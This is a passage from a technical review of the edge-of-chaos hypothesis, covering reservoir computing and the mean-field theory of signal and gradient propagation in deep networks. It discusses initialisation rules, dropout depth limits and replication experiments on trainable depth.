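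Büsing, Schrauwen and Legenstein (2010), in *Connectivity, Dynamics, and Memory in Reservoir Computing with Binary and Analog Neurons*, rounded the output of tanh units to a limited number of levels, from two (binary units) to 64. Performance was again best in the transition region, but for binary units the width of that region depended on the number of connections. Sparsely connected binary networks passed gradually from order to chaos and performed well over a fairly broad range of weights. In densely connected ones, the transition was sharper, the range narrower and the performance worse. With 64 levels, the number of connections made little difference.

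The flip probabilities may explain part of this. In a binary network without external input, each step multiplies a small difference by 4/3 when units have four inputs, but by about 3.1 when they have 24. A dense network can therefore move much further into chaos as its weights grow relative to the input. Büsing and colleagues also found that the memory capacity of binary networks grows only as the logarithm of the number of units. Going from 100 units to 200 adds about as much memory as going from 1,000 to 2,000, so even a reservoir at the edge of chaos needs an enormous number of binary units for a long memory.

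### Reservoirs that work better away from the edge

Carroll (2020), in *Do Reservoir Computers Work Best at the Edge of Chaos?*, noted that most simulations supporting the rule had used tanh-type neurons. He instead tested reservoirs of 100 nodes whose response is a cubic polynomial. Because this response lacks the flat ends of tanh, activity past the boundary grows without bound instead of becoming chaotic, so Carroll uses the term "edge of stability". In several of the simulations, activity grew without bound while the overall Lyapunov exponent was still negative. Small differences between trajectories shrank on average, but they grew in some of the states the reservoir passed through.

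In one task, the reservoir received the variable x from the Lorenz system, a set of three equations with a chaotic solution, and the readout had to reproduce the variable z. With one choice of node parameters, the error was lowest just before the reservoir became unstable, as the edge-of-chaos rule predicts, but with another, the error rose as the reservoir approached the edge.

Carroll traced the failure to a loss of synchronisation. For a readout to recover z, the reservoir's state has to be a well-behaved function of the Lorenz system's state. Close to the edge, disturbances in the reservoir die out slowly. If they die out more slowly than the Lorenz system contracts in its most strongly contracting direction, the reservoir's signals can have a higher fractal dimension than the Lorenz system's 2.06. The two systems then no longer match closely enough for the readout to work. *Dimension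 of Reservoir Computers* (2019) describes the same mechanism.

A further comparison is harder for defenders of the rule to dismiss, because the reservoir stayed the same and only the task changed. Carroll moved a reservoir that updates in discrete steps towards the edge by raising one parameter. On the Lorenz task, the error fell all the way to the edge. On a task built from a different chaotic system, whose signals change faster, the error was lowest well before the edge. Synchronisation was intact this time, but the reservoir had become too slow to follow the signal, so the long memory that is supposed to be the advantage of the edge made the output worse.

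In these simulations, the reservoir visited the greatest variety of states, measured by entropy, at the edge. Langton's intuition about rich dynamics was right for these reservoirs, but the richest dynamics did not always give the lowest error. *Mutual Information and the Edge of Chaos in Reservoir Computers* (Carroll, 2019) had already reported that performance at the edge can be best for some parameters and poor for others.

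Despite Carroll's counterexamples, Bertschinger and Natschläger's 2004 evidence still stands for threshold units and tasks that combine several past inputs. Carroll searched at random for parameters that would give examples of both kinds, so the examples show that the rule isn't universal, but not how often it fails. The tasks also differ, since Carroll's readouts reproduced a continuous signal, while parity is a classification task. Carroll leaves open whether classification needs the same kind of synchronisation.

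Legenstein and Maass had reached a similar conclusion using simulations of brain-like circuits, whose neurons communicate by brief pulses, or spikes. They tried 90 combinations of connection range and connection strength, and trained readouts to classify noisy spike patterns. The line where the Lyapunov exponent is zero ran through the region of best performance. They still called it an unsatisfactory predictor, because a line cannot mark out a region of good settings and because tasks based on firing rates favoured a different region from tasks based on spike patterns. *Reservoir as a Dynamical System* (2026), a tutorial review, also cites Carroll's work as showing that the edge-of-chaos hypothesis does not always hold.

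The input also moves the edge of chaos. Carroll's discrete-time reservoir became unstable at a lower parameter value with the Lorenz signal than with the faster one. In tanh networks, a strong fluctuating input pushes neurons towards the flat ends of the tanh curve, where small differences shrink, so chaos begins at a higher gain. The threshold g = 1 holds for a network without input, so a tanh reservoir with a gain of exactly 1 and a strong fluctuating input operates some way inside the ordered phase.

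### Heavy-tailed weights and a wider edge

If the best setting depends on the task and the input, a network that stays near the edge over a wide range of gains would be easier to use. One way to get this is to change the distribution of the weights. The recurrent models above mostly use bell-curve weights, where extreme values are very rare, but researchers measuring brain tissue consistently find a few connections far stronger than the rest. Xie, Mihalas and Kuśmierz (2025), in *Slow Transition to Low-Dimensional Chaos in Heavy-Tailed Recurrent Neural Networks*, studied tanh networks whose weights come from a family of distributions with a tail index α. At α = 2 the distribution is the bell curve. Below 2, the probability density of a large weight w falls only as |w|^(−1−α), so a few huge weights dominate.

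Mean-field theory predicts that such a network has no ordered phase in the infinite-width limit. The largest weight tends to increase with the number of weights drawn, so some disturbance grows no matter how low the gain is. However, Xie and colleagues found a clear transition in networks of finite size and calculated its position with the annealed approximation.

For α below 2, the critical gain falls with the number of neurons N as 1/(ln N)^(1/α). At α = 1, going from 1,000 to 10,000 neurons lowers it by roughly a quarter, while with Gaussian weights it hardly changes. Each recurrent network with fixed weights had a sharp transition at its own gain. These gains were scattered around the predicted value, more widely in small networks. The infinite-width theory therefore describes heavy-tailed networks poorly, even at sizes where it works well for Gaussian weights.

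Xie and colleagues then measured the largest Lyapunov exponent in networks of 1,000 to 10,000 neurons. With bell-curve weights, it rose steeply once the gain passed the critical value. With α between 1 and 2, it rose more slowly, so the network stayed close to the edge of chaos over a wider range of gains. Weak random input gave similar results. With α below 1, the exponent stayed near zero as the gain increased, then turned negative again at high gain.

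Although heavy-tailed networks have a wider margin, near the transition they have fewer directions in which disturbances grow or fade slowly, and their activity occupies fewer dimensions. Slow directions can hold information about past inputs, so Xie and colleagues expect such a network to need more neurons for the same memory. They measured the dynamics of untrained networks and did not train readouts, so we do not yet know whether heavy-tailed reservoirs are easier to tune in practice. Carroll's results suggest that any benefit will depend on the task, because a wider edge helps little when the best setting is far from it.

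## The view that deep networks should start at the edge of chaos

The behaviour of an untrained deep network is much easier to calculate than a reservoir's, because each layer has new random weights. *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos* (Poole, Lahiri and colleagues, 2016) calculated how such a network transforms one input and a pair of inputs, and located the boundary between order and chaos. A follow-up, *Deep Information Propagation* (Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues, 2016), extended the calculation to gradients and argued that extremely deep networks can be trained only if they start close to that boundary.

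### One input and its signal size

We assume that every layer has N neurons and treat the layer number l as time. The signal size q^l is the mean square of the summed inputs h_i^l over the neurons of layer l. Each summed input consists of N terms W_ij^l φ(h_j^(l−1)) and a bias. The weights W^l are drawn afresh, so they are independent of the earlier layers. Each term therefore has mean zero and variance (σ_w²/N) φ(h_j^(l−1))². The variance of the summed input is then σ_w² times the average of φ² over the previous layer, plus σ_b². Since a sum of independent bell-curve variables also follows a bell curve, this variance is all we need to know about the layer.

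In a very wide layer, the average over neurons equals its expected value. This gives the first of the theory's two recursions:

q^l = σ_w² E[φ(√(q^(l−1)) z)²] + σ_b².

Here z is a random number drawn from the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and E is the average over z. The mean-field step replaces the average over neurons with its expected value. When the weights are drawn from a bell curve, this is the only approximation, and its errors shrink as the layers get wider.

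When each layer has its own random weights, one number per layer is enough, whereas the recurrent model of Sompolinsky, Crisanti and Sommers needs a function of the time difference.

For tanh, the recursion takes q to a fixed value q*, at which the signal size stays the same from layer to layer. Without biases, q* is zero if σ_w² is below 1, so every input fades away, but if σ_w² is above 1, small signals grow and large ones shrink until they reach a positive q*. Any bias variance above zero also keeps q* positive, because the biases add new random numbers at each layer. In Poole and colleagues' simulations of tanh networks with 1,000 neurons per layer, the recursion predicted the signal size in individual networks well, and q often settled within about four layers.

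### Two inputs and the stretch factor

Signal size measures how strongly a layer responds to an input, but not whether the layer still distinguishes that input from another. For this we need the correlation c between the sums that two inputs produce in the same layer. Once both signal sizes have settled at q*, the same reasoning gives the second recursion:

c^l = (σ_w² E[φ(u₁) φ(u₂)] + σ_b²) / q*.

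The variables u₁ and u₂ are what a neuron in the previous layer receives from the two inputs. Both have variance q*, and their correlation is c^(l−1). We can construct them from two independent standard normal variables, z₁ and z₂, by setting u₁ = √q* z₁ and u₂ = √q* (c z₁ + √(1 − c²) z₂), where c is short for c^(l−1).

If c = 1, then u₁ and u₂ are equal, the numerator is the same as in the recursion for q, and the result is again 1. Identical inputs stay identical in every network. What happens to nearly identical inputs depends on the slope of the recursion at c = 1, which is

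χ₁ = σ_w² E[φ′(√q* z)²].

Near c = 1, each layer multiplies the dissimilarity 1 − c by this stretch factor.

The formula also follows from tracking a small difference between two inputs through one layer. If the summed input to neuron j differs by a small amount δ_j, its output differs by φ′(h_j)δ_j. The next layer adds up these differences with random weights of variance σ_w²/N, so the mean square difference becomes σ_w² times the average of φ′(h_j)²δ_j². Large weights stretch differences, and the flat ends of tanh, where φ′ is close to zero, shrink them. The biases are the same for both inputs, so they cancel and affect χ₁ only through q*.

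When χ₁ is below 1, the network is in the ordered phase and the correlation between any two inputs tends to 1. When χ₁ is above 1, the network is in the chaotic phase and the correlation tends to a fixed value, c*, below 1. Nearly identical inputs separate and very different inputs become more alike, until all pairs are equally similar.

Poole and colleagues followed this change by raising the weight variance while keeping the standard deviation of the biases at 0.3. The correlation c* stayed at 1 until χ₁ crossed 1, then declined. With very large weights it approached 0, so any two inputs ended up unrelated. Poole and colleagues describe a competition in which the weights and the nonlinearity make inputs less alike, while the shared biases make them more alike.

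### The phase diagram of tanh networks

On a plot with weight variance on the horizontal axis and bias variance on the vertical axis, the critical line starts on the horizontal axis at σ_w² = 1 and rises to the right, slowly at first. The ordered phase lies above and to the left of the line, and the chaotic phase below and to the right. The starting point matches the threshold g = 1 for recurrent networks, since g² corresponds to σ_w². The line slopes to the right because larger biases push neurons towards the flat ends of tanh, so the weights must be larger to keep χ₁ at 1. Strong external input delays chaos in recurrent networks for the same reason.

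Caesar gives the line in closed form. Write V for E[φ(√q* z)²] and P for E[φ′(√q* z)²]. Setting χ₁ = 1 gives σ_w² = 1/P, and inserting this into the recursion for q gives σ_b² = q* − V/P. One can therefore choose a signal size q* and calculate the point on the line that produces it. For q* = 0.765, numerical integration gives V = 0.346 and P = 0.513, so the weight variance is 1.95 and the bias variance is 0.09. Poole and colleagues' example also uses a bias variance of 0.09, so their networks became chaotic at a weight variance of 1.95. The same formulas give the other points in this table.

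| Signal size q* | Weight variance σ_w² | Bias variance σ_b² |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 1.39 | 0.008 |
| 0.57 | 1.76 | 0.05 |
| 0.765 | 1.95 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 2.15 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 2.86 | 0.51 |

*On the Impact of the Activation Function on Deep Neural Networks Training* (Hayou, Doucet and Rousseau, 2019) starts from the bias variance instead. Its procedure repeatedly replaces q with σ_b² + V/P until q stops changing, then sets σ_w² to 1/P.

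Networks on different parts of the line behave differently, even though χ₁ is 1 everywhere on it. Near the starting point, most sums fall where tanh is almost straight, so the network is nearly linear. Further along, more sums fall on its flat ends. *Criticality versus uniformity in deep neural networks* (2023) reports that this saturation eventually hinders learning in tanh networks, even when they start exactly on the line.

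### How far information travels

In the ordered phase, the dissimilarity of two inputs eventually falls in proportion to χ₁^l, which can also be written e^(−l/ξ_c) with

ξ_c = −1/ln χ₁.

This depth scale, ξ_c, is analogous to the correlation length of a magnet. When χ₁ = 0.95, ξ_c is about 19.5 layers, so only 0.6% of the dissimilarity remains after 100 layers. As χ₁ approaches 1, its logarithm approaches zero and ξ_c grows without limit.

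On the chaotic side, χ₁ = 1.05 would multiply a very small dissimilarity by about 130 over 100 layers. This growth stops once the correlation nears c*. The depth scale ξ_c therefore describes the approach to c* on this side, and it comes from the slope of the recursion at c*, σ_w² E[φ′(u₁)φ′(u₂)]. This slope also reaches 1 at the edge, so ξ_c diverges as the edge is approached from either side.

Schoenholz and colleagues derived a separate depth scale, ξ_q, for the signal size. Near q*, each layer multiplies the deviation of q from q* by χ₁ + σ_w² E[φ″(√q* z) φ(√q* z)]. For tanh the second term is always negative, because the curve bends towards the horizontal on both sides. At the point above it is about −0.55, so each layer leaves 45% of the deviation and ξ_q is only 1.3 layers. Even on the edge, a tanh network loses information about the size of an input within a few layers. It keeps information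 about how inputs relate to one another, and *Dropout Universality* (2026) accordingly describes the edge of chaos as primarily a matter of ξ_c.

Even with an infinite depth scale, larger dissimilarities decay. By Caesar's rule, a layer at χ₁ = 1 turns a dissimilarity ε into ε − κε², where κ depends on the curvature of φ and is about 0.23 at the worked point. Over 100 layers, inputs with a correlation of 0.99 keep 81% of their dissimilarity, but inputs with a correlation of 0.9 keep only 30%. The loss is faster for ReLU. Hayou and colleagues prove that the dissimilarity in a ReLU network on the edge tends to 9π²/(2l²), however different the inputs were. At layer 100 this is about 0.004, compared with about 0.04 for the tanh network, where the dissimilarity tends to 1/(κl). Both decay far more slowly than an exponential, and the difference between ReLU and tanh is one of Hayou and colleagues'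 arguments for smooth activation functions.

The divergence also depends on identical inputs staying identical. Dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off some neurons for each example, breaks this condition because two copies of the same input pass through different sets of active neurons and come out slightly different. Schoenholz and colleagues show that with any amount of dropout, c = 1 is no longer a fixed point and ξ_c remains finite at every weight variance.

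### Gradients follow the same factor

Backpropagation computes an error signal δ_i^l for each neuron, which is the derivative of the loss with respect to that neuron's summed input:

δ_i^l = φ′(h_i^l) Σ_j W_ji^(l+1) δ_j^(l+1).

To find its typical size, square both sides and average over the random weights. If the weights are independent of the error signals, products of two different weights average to zero and each squared weight contributes σ_w²/N. The slope φ′ contributes E[φ′²]. For layers of equal width, this gives

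mean of (δ^l)² = χ₁ × mean of (δ^(l+1))².

The same factor, χ₁, scales small differences between inputs on the forward pass and gradients on the backward pass, so in a very deep network the first and last layers receive gradients of similar size only if χ₁ is close to 1.

The weak point in this derivation is the assumption of independence. The error signal δ^(l+1) contains the slopes φ′(h^(l+1)), and the network computed h^(l+1) using the same weights that carry the error backwards. Schoenholz and colleagues worked around this by assuming that the backward pass uses a fresh copy of the weights. According to *Feature Learning and Signal Propagation in Deep Neural Networks* (2021), researchers used this assumption widely as an approximation before a proof showed that it gives the exact covariance of gradients at infinite width. In *Tensor Programs III*, Yang (2020) gives one justification by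 proving that as a random network gets wider, its summed inputs become independent of its weights, in a technical sense from random matrix theory. The proof covers only random weights, not trained ones.

Schoenholz and colleagues also tested the prediction directly by feeding MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images, to untrained networks of 240 layers with 300 neurons each and measuring the gradient in every layer. The squared gradient changed exponentially with depth over many orders of magnitude, vanishing towards the input in the ordered phase and exploding in the chaotic phase. The measured rates agreed well with ln χ₁, apart from deviations near the edge of chaos, which the researchers attributed mainly to the networks' limited size.

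Training also depends on how gradients from different examples are related. Schoenholz and colleagues found that each layer multiplies the covariance between two examples' gradients by σ_w² E[φ′(u₁)φ′(u₂)], the slope of the correlation recursion. In the chaotic phase this factor is below 1 at c*, while χ₁ is above 1. Each example's gradient therefore explodes as it propagates backward, while gradients from different examples become less correlated. Since a training step usually averages over many examples, the early layers of a deep chaotic network receive large updates with little shared direction.

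### Two older rules that lie on the edge

Two well-known initialisation rules predate this theory and satisfy its condition. In *Understanding the difficulty of training deep feedforward neural networks*, Glorot and Bengio (2010) considered networks with tanh-like activation functions and assumed that the sums start out small enough for φ to be nearly a straight line with slope 1. Each weight must then have variance 1/n to keep the variance of the signal constant from layer to layer, where n is the width of the layer before the weights. To keep the variance of the gradient constant, n must instead be the width of the layer after them. As a compromise, they set the variance of each weight to 2 divided by the sum of the two widths.

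When all layers have the same width, the two conditions agree and give σ_w² = 1. Glorot and Bengio set the biases to zero, so their rule is the starting point of the critical line for tanh networks. The common initialization they wanted to replace has σ_w² = 1/3, well inside the ordered phase. It shrinks the squared gradient by a factor of at least 3 per layer, or at least 243 over five layers.

The drawback of the starting point is that q* is zero there. In an infinitely wide tanh network, Caesar's formula gives a signal size of about 1/(2l) at layer l, or 0.005 after 100 layers. For signals that small, tanh is nearly a straight line, and a stack of linear layers can compute no more than a single one. Glorot and Bengio themselves warned that overly linear units compute nothing interesting.

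For ReLU, the averages need no numerical integration. Half of the sums are negative and become zero, so E[φ²] is q/2. The slope is 1 for half of the neurons and 0 for the rest, so E[φ′²] is 1/2. The recursion for the signal size is therefore

q^l = (σ_w²/2) q^(l−1) + σ_b²,

and the stretch factor is χ₁ = σ_w²/2. It equals 1 when σ_w² = 2. At that weight variance each layer adds σ_b² to the signal size, which grows forever unless the biases are zero. The edge of chaos for ReLU is therefore a single point, with a weight variance of 2 and no biases.

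*Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) had already recommended this, with a variance of 2/n for each weight. He and colleagues calculated how the variance of the signal changes going forward and how the variance of the gradient changes going backward, and found the same factor of one half per layer in both. Glorot and Bengio's rule gives χ₁ = 1/2 when applied to ReLU, which shrinks squared gradients about a billionfold over 30 layers. In He and colleagues' experiments, a 30-layer network trained with their rule but stalled with Glorot and Bengio's.

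Both rules aim to keep the size of signals and gradients constant, and their derivations don't compare two inputs. The edge of chaos is a condition on the differences between inputs. The two conditions coincide for ReLU and linear activations because the output equals the slope times the input, so a layer scales signals and small differences alike. They differ for tanh, where the signal size settles at q* everywhere on the phase diagram, including deep inside the ordered and chaotic phases. A steady signal size in a tanh network therefore doesn't show whether differences survive, and a designer needs the second recursion to find out.

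ReLU networks also lack the chaotic phase that tanh networks have. Without biases, multiplying all weights by the same positive number rescales every sum but leaves the correlation between inputs unchanged. Raising σ_w² above 2 makes signals and gradients explode, but it does not make similar inputs less alike, because ReLU is unbounded and does not force the amplified signals back into a fixed range. Schoenholz and colleagues excluded such functions from their framework for this reason, and Hayou and colleagues call the ReLU point a weak version of the edge of chaos.

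### The case for intermediate sensitivity

The argument against initializing a deep network in the ordered phase is that its output barely depends on its input. Hayou and colleagues sampled random networks from this phase, with 20 layers of 300 neurons each, and found that the outputs were nearly constant over the whole range of inputs. Training must then separate examples that produce almost the same output, using gradients that are very small in the early layers.

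Poole and colleagues' paper was mainly about an advantage of the chaotic phase, which is that random networks in it compute complicated functions. They measured this complexity by sending a circle of inputs through a network. Each layer multiplies the length of the curve by √χ₁. Stretching alone would leave a larger and flatter circle, just as inflating a balloon flattens its surface, but the bends in φ add new curvature in every layer. In the chaotic phase the two effects balance, so the curve's typical curvature stays constant while its length, and therefore the number of turns it makes, grows exponentially with depth.

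The number of turns is the total angle through which the curve's direction rotates, divided by a full circle. Poole and colleagues' equations imply that the square of this number grows in each layer by an amount proportional to the squared length of the curve. In the ordered phase, the curve shrinks to a point, so the number of turns soon stops growing. At the edge of chaos, the curve's length is constant, so the number of turns grows as the square root of depth. The table applies the formulas to three 100-layer tanh networks with a bias variance of 0.05.

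| Weight variance | χ₁ | Small squared distances and squared gradients | Turns in the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.55 | 0.95 | shrink to 0.6% | 4 |
| 1.76 | 1 | stay the same | 10 |
| 2.01 | 1.05 | grow 130-fold | 57 |

With 200 layers, the ordered network would still produce about 4 turns, the one at the edge of chaos 14, and the chaotic one more than 600.

A shallow network cannot match this growth. Poole and colleagues proved that in a network with a single hidden layer and a bounded, non-decreasing activation function, the length of the curve, scaled to allow for the number of neurons, can grow no faster than the square root of the width, whatever the weights are. When they trained linear readouts on random networks to reproduce rapidly varying functions, deep chaotic networks succeeded, but shallow networks failed even with 10,000 neurons. They also traced a flat boundary between two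 classes back from the output to the input and found that parts of it became exponentially more curved with depth. A chaotic network can therefore turn an intricate boundary between inputs into a flat one at its output.

On its own, this argument would favour starting as far into chaos as possible, but the complexity is that of a random function, and the chaotic network gains it by losing the similarity between inputs. A handwritten 7 and a slightly shifted copy of it end up no more alike than a 7 and a 2, because the correlation between any two inputs converges to c*. Hayou and colleagues note that in the limit of infinite width and depth, such a network computes a function that is discontinuous everywhere.

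Schoenholz and colleagues suggest why this matters for learning. An infinitely wide random network corresponds to a Gaussian process, a random function whose statistics depend only on how strongly its values at each pair of inputs are correlated. A method that predicts from such a process uses those correlations to apply what it learns from one example to similar inputs. If all pairs are equally correlated, knowing the right answer for an image of a 7 helps the method classify a shifted copy of that image no more than it helps with any other image.

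Exploding gradients are the other drawback, and Poole and colleagues describe a related effect they call weight chaos. Later layers amplify a small change in an early layer's weights just as they amplify a small change in the input, so the function at the output can change drastically. They present this as further evidence of expressive power, but it is a problem for gradient descent. A gradient is reliable only for small changes in the function, and in a deep chaotic network even a tiny step in the weights may cause a larger one.

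The edge is attractive as a compromise. Gradients keep their size, nearby inputs stay close without merging, and the network's function still becomes slowly more intricate with each layer. But the argument doesn't require χ₁ to be exactly 1, because real networks have a limited number of layers. Poole and colleagues use the term "transient chaos" because the amplification lasts only as many steps as there are layers. Over ten layers, a small squared distance shrinks to 60% of its original value at χ₁ = 0.95 and grows by 63% at χ₁ = 1.05, so a network that shallow could start well inside either phase and lose little.

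Schoenholz and colleagues therefore hypothesise that a network can train only if its depth is not much greater than ξ_c, so deeper networks have to start closer to the edge. They propose this as a necessary condition. It does not determine how fast a network that meets it will learn or how well it will do on new data.

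## Whether distance from the edge predicts which networks train

If the hypothesis of Schoenholz and colleagues is right, networks whose weight variance puts them near the edge of chaos should train even when very deep, while those far from it should train only when shallow. Their measurements on untrained networks had already agreed with the theory, in which squared gradients grow or shrink by a factor of e every ξ_∇ = 1/|ln χ₁| layers. But a network with small gradients might still learn, just more slowly, so testing the hypothesis also required training networks.

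### The training maps

Schoenholz and colleagues trained plain, fully connected networks of 10 to 300 layers on MNIST and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. They varied the weight variance from 1 to 4 and held the bias variance at 0.05, which puts the edge at a weight variance of 1.76. They used two optimisers, which are rules for turning gradients into training steps. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) moves each weight in proportion to its gradient on a small batch of examples. RMSProp also divides by the recent size of that weight's gradient, so weights with small gradients still move.

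Each map shows training accuracy after a fixed number of steps. The MNIST maps show it after 200 and 14,000 steps of SGD and after 300 steps of RMSProp, and the CIFAR-10 map shows it after 2,000 steps of SGD. On all of them, the networks that had learned lay in a region around the edge, and those closer to the edge learned faster. The researchers drew curves on the 200-step map at one to six times the depth scale ξ_c and found that networks trained up to a depth of about 6ξ_c.

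At χ₁ = 0.95, for example, ξ_c is 19.5 layers and the limit is about 117 layers. Training 300 layers from the ordered phase would require a χ₁ of at least 0.98.

The factor of 6 comes from comparing curves with the map, and no theory predicts it. Schoenholz and colleagues wrote only that understanding it would be interesting. The signal remaining at a depth of 6ξ_c doesn't obviously explain why learning would stop there. In the ordered phase, a small dissimilarity between two inputs has shrunk to 0.25% of its original value by that depth. The squared gradient has shrunk by the same factor, so the gradient is about a twentieth of its size at the output.

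### Dropout separates two explanations

In the ordered phase, ξ_c and ξ_∇ are equal, so a network that is too deep both loses the differences between its inputs and has vanishing gradients. The maps alone can't show which of the two prevents training. The RMSProp map hints that gradient size doesn't fully explain the failure, since RMSProp largely compensates for small gradients.

Dropout allows a sharper test. Suppose each neuron stays active with probability ρ, and the network multiplies the active neurons' outputs by 1/ρ to compensate for the dropped ones. For a single input, this has the same effect on signal size as raising the weight variance from σ_w² to σ_w²/ρ. There is therefore still a weight variance that keeps gradients at a constant size through any number of layers. But dropout also keeps ξ_c finite at every weight variance, so correlations no longer have a critical point. If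 only gradient size mattered, very deep networks with dropout would still train at the weight variance that keeps gradients constant.

When Schoenholz and colleagues repeated the MNIST experiment with 99% of neurons active, the deepest trainable networks had only about 100 layers. The limit was lower still with 98% and 94% active, and ξ_c continued to predict the trainable region well.

One can check the figure of 100 with the earlier rule that a layer on the edge turns a dissimilarity ε into ε − κε². Dropout adds a small amount h in every layer, where h is roughly proportional to the share of neurons that it silences. The dissimilarity therefore settles where κε² = h, at ε = √(h/κ). Near this value, each layer multiplies any remaining deviation by about 1 − 2√(κh), which gives

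ξ_c ≈ 1/(2√(κh)).

For tanh networks at the edge point in the maps, κ is about 0.16, and silencing 1% of neurons makes h about 0.009. The formula then gives ξ_c as 13 layers, and the full recursion gives about 15. Six times 15 is 90 layers, close to the observed limit.

In *Dropout Universality*, Fernandez Sarmiento turned this kind of calculation into a scaling theory with two universality classes, one for smooth activation functions and one for functions with a kink, such as ReLU. For smooth functions, the depth scale ξ_c at the edge is proportional to 1/√h, so doubling it requires cutting dropout to a quarter. For kinked functions, it is proportional to 1/∛h, so doubling it requires cutting dropout to an eighth. The laws differ because two nearly identical sums can fall on opposite sides of zero, where ReLU passes one and blocks the other. This replaces the ε² term with one in ε^(3/2).

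Pretorius, Van Biljon and colleagues (2018), in *Critical initialisation for deep signal propagation in noisy rectifier neural networks*, analysed ReLU networks with several kinds of noise. With dropout, the weight variance that keeps the signal size constant is 2ρ instead of 2, where ρ is the fraction of neurons kept, and the biases must be zero. When dropout keeps half the neurons, this variance equals 1, which is Glorot and Bengio's value. That may help explain why their rule worked with dropout in early ReLU networks. With additive noise, no critical initialisation exists, because at a weight variance of 2 every layer contributes more noise and ReLU has no upper bound to limit the total.

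Even with the corrected weight variance, the depth limits are severe. Their formula for ξ_c, multiplied by 6, gives a limit of about 37 layers when dropout switches off 1% of neurons, 14 layers at 10% and 5 at 50%. Pretorius and colleagues trained such networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs (passes through the training data). The loss on held-out images became poor at a depth of 6ξ_c, but this limit matched the loss on the training images less well. They also concluded that gradients must vanish in these networks unless each layer is wider than the one before. However, their backward calculation omits the factor 1/ρ that scales the active neurons. When that factor is included, as in later derivations, the gradient size stays constant at a weight variance of 2ρ, which the dropout test assumes.

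### Spending dropout on fewer layers

Because of the square root in the scaling law, silencing 20% of neurons instead of 10% makes information about similarity fade only about 1.4 times as fast. A network with 20% dropout in half its layers therefore loses less of this information than one with 10% throughout, and its effective depth scale is about 1.4 times as long. This argument does not determine which layers should have the dropout, but *Dropout Universality* recommends those nearest the input, on the grounds that noise there affects more of the layers that follow.

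In six-layer networks trained on CIFAR-10, applying 20% dropout to the last three layers instead of the first three raised the final test loss from 1.82 to 3.62 and lowered accuracy from 43.1% to 39.5%. Over 25 random seeds, using 30% dropout in the first two layers instead of a uniform 10% lowered the test loss by 23% at the end of training, but by only 2% at the best point of each run. Most of the benefit was therefore a smaller rise in test loss late in training. Six layers is well below the 14-layer limit for ReLU networks at 10% dropout, so the experiment does not test whether such schedules make deeper networks trainable.

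### A different factor, and a second limit

*Mean field theory for deep dropout networks* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2019) is the closest replication of the maps. It used the same ranges of weight variance and nearly the same depths, on the same two datasets. When it repeated the MNIST experiment with the same SGD learning rates but for 2,000 steps, networks trained well beyond 6ξ_c. A limit of 12ξ_∇ fitted better. In the ordered phase this is exactly twice the original limit, or about 234 layers at χ₁ = 0.95.

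The number of training steps may account for much of the difference. At 12ξ_∇ the gradient in the first layer is about 1/400 of its size at the output, 20 times smaller than at 6ξ_∇. Such a network can still learn given enough steps, and Huang and colleagues trained for ten times as many steps as were used for the map that gave the factor of 6. They also point out that 6ξ_c was too low for two of the original maps, those with 2,000 and 14,000 steps. This counts against Schoenholz and colleagues' claim that the limit does not obviously depend on the duration of training.

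In their replication, Huang and colleagues also dispute that ξ_c alone limits depth. In the chaotic phase without dropout, ξ_∇ is shorter than ξ_c, and 12ξ_c overestimated how deep a trainable network could be. With dropout, ξ_c set the limit for small weights and ξ_∇ for large ones. They therefore propose that a network trains if its depth is below 12 times the smaller scale. The original dropout result partly holds, because ξ_c is the smaller scale near the former edge, but exploding gradients can also limit depth.

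They also offer a less convincing theoretical reason. In their simulations of dropout networks, the product of two inputs' gradients changed with depth at the rate set by χ₁, not ξ_c. For nonlinear networks, however, they averaged the absolute values of these products. That average stays large whenever both gradients are large, even if they point in unrelated directions, so it can't show that different examples would still change the weights in similar ways.

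In another of their experiments, on the edge without dropout, the number of steps needed to reach 25% accuracy on CIFAR-10 depended only on the learning rate multiplied by the depth, for networks of 50 to 400 layers. A network four times as deep therefore needs a learning rate four times smaller to get there in the same number of steps. Schoenholz and colleagues had searched learning rates in factors of ten, and settled on one SGD rate for networks of up to about 200 layers and a tenth of it for deeper ones. Some networks on the original maps may have failed, or just trained slowly, because that rate did not suit their depth.

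The maps are therefore good evidence about how fast plain networks start to learn on small image sets. They support the claim that deeper networks can be trained near the edge than on either side of it, but they do not establish a fixed maximum depth.

### Networks that the rule does not sort

The rule allows almost any reasonable initialisation in a shallow network. Pretorius, Eloff and colleagues (2019) tested this in *If dropout limits trainable depth, does critical initialisation still matter?*, using 12,320 ReLU networks of 2 to 20 layers. They drew 1,120 combinations of dataset, width, depth, dropout rate and training settings, and trained each one from the critical weight variance and from ten others. For seven of the ten, average training accuracy after 100 epochs was within 0.07 standard deviations of the critical case. Only the two largest weight variances, which bring signals near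 the limits of 32-bit arithmetic, did much worse, by about 1.1 standard deviations.

This fits the theory, and Pretorius and colleagues don't dispute that the critical point matters in very deep networks, such as convolutional networks of 10,000 layers. Two features of the experiment limit what it can show. The standard deviation covers four datasets and a thousandfold range of learning rates, so a difference that is a small fraction of it could still be noticeable for a particular network. Also, in a ReLU network without biases, the weight variance doesn't affect how fast inputs become alike.

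Deep networks are a harder case for the rule. In tests from November 2026, Caesar trained tanh networks with 64 neurons per layer on MNIST for two epochs, choosing the learning rate separately for each initialisation and depth. The table gives averages over a hundred networks.

| Starting point | Accuracy, 32 layers | Accuracy, 96 layers | Networks reaching 85% training accuracy, 96 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
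| Weight variance 1/3, deep in the ordered phase | 11% | 11% | 0 |
| Weight variance 1, on the edge with zero biases | 94.4% | 71% | 10 |
| Weight variance 2, in the chaotic phase | 93.9% | 57% | 0 |
| On the edge with a small bias variance | 95.1% | 89% | 88 |

The rule correctly predicts the top row. With a weight variance of 1/3, ξ_c is less than one layer and the limit is at most 5 layers, and these networks did no better than always guessing the most common digit. The rule is also right about the other rows at 32 layers, but at 96 layers it fails twice. With a weight variance of 2 and zero biases, χ₁ is about 1.10, and both 6ξ_c and 12ξ_∇ allow slightly more than 120 layers, yet none of these networks reached 85%. With a weight variance of 1, the network starts exactly on the edge, where the theory gives no depth limit, but nine in ten still fell short of 85%. ReLU networks with He initialization,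 which also start on the edge, went from 91% at 32 layers to 49% at 96.

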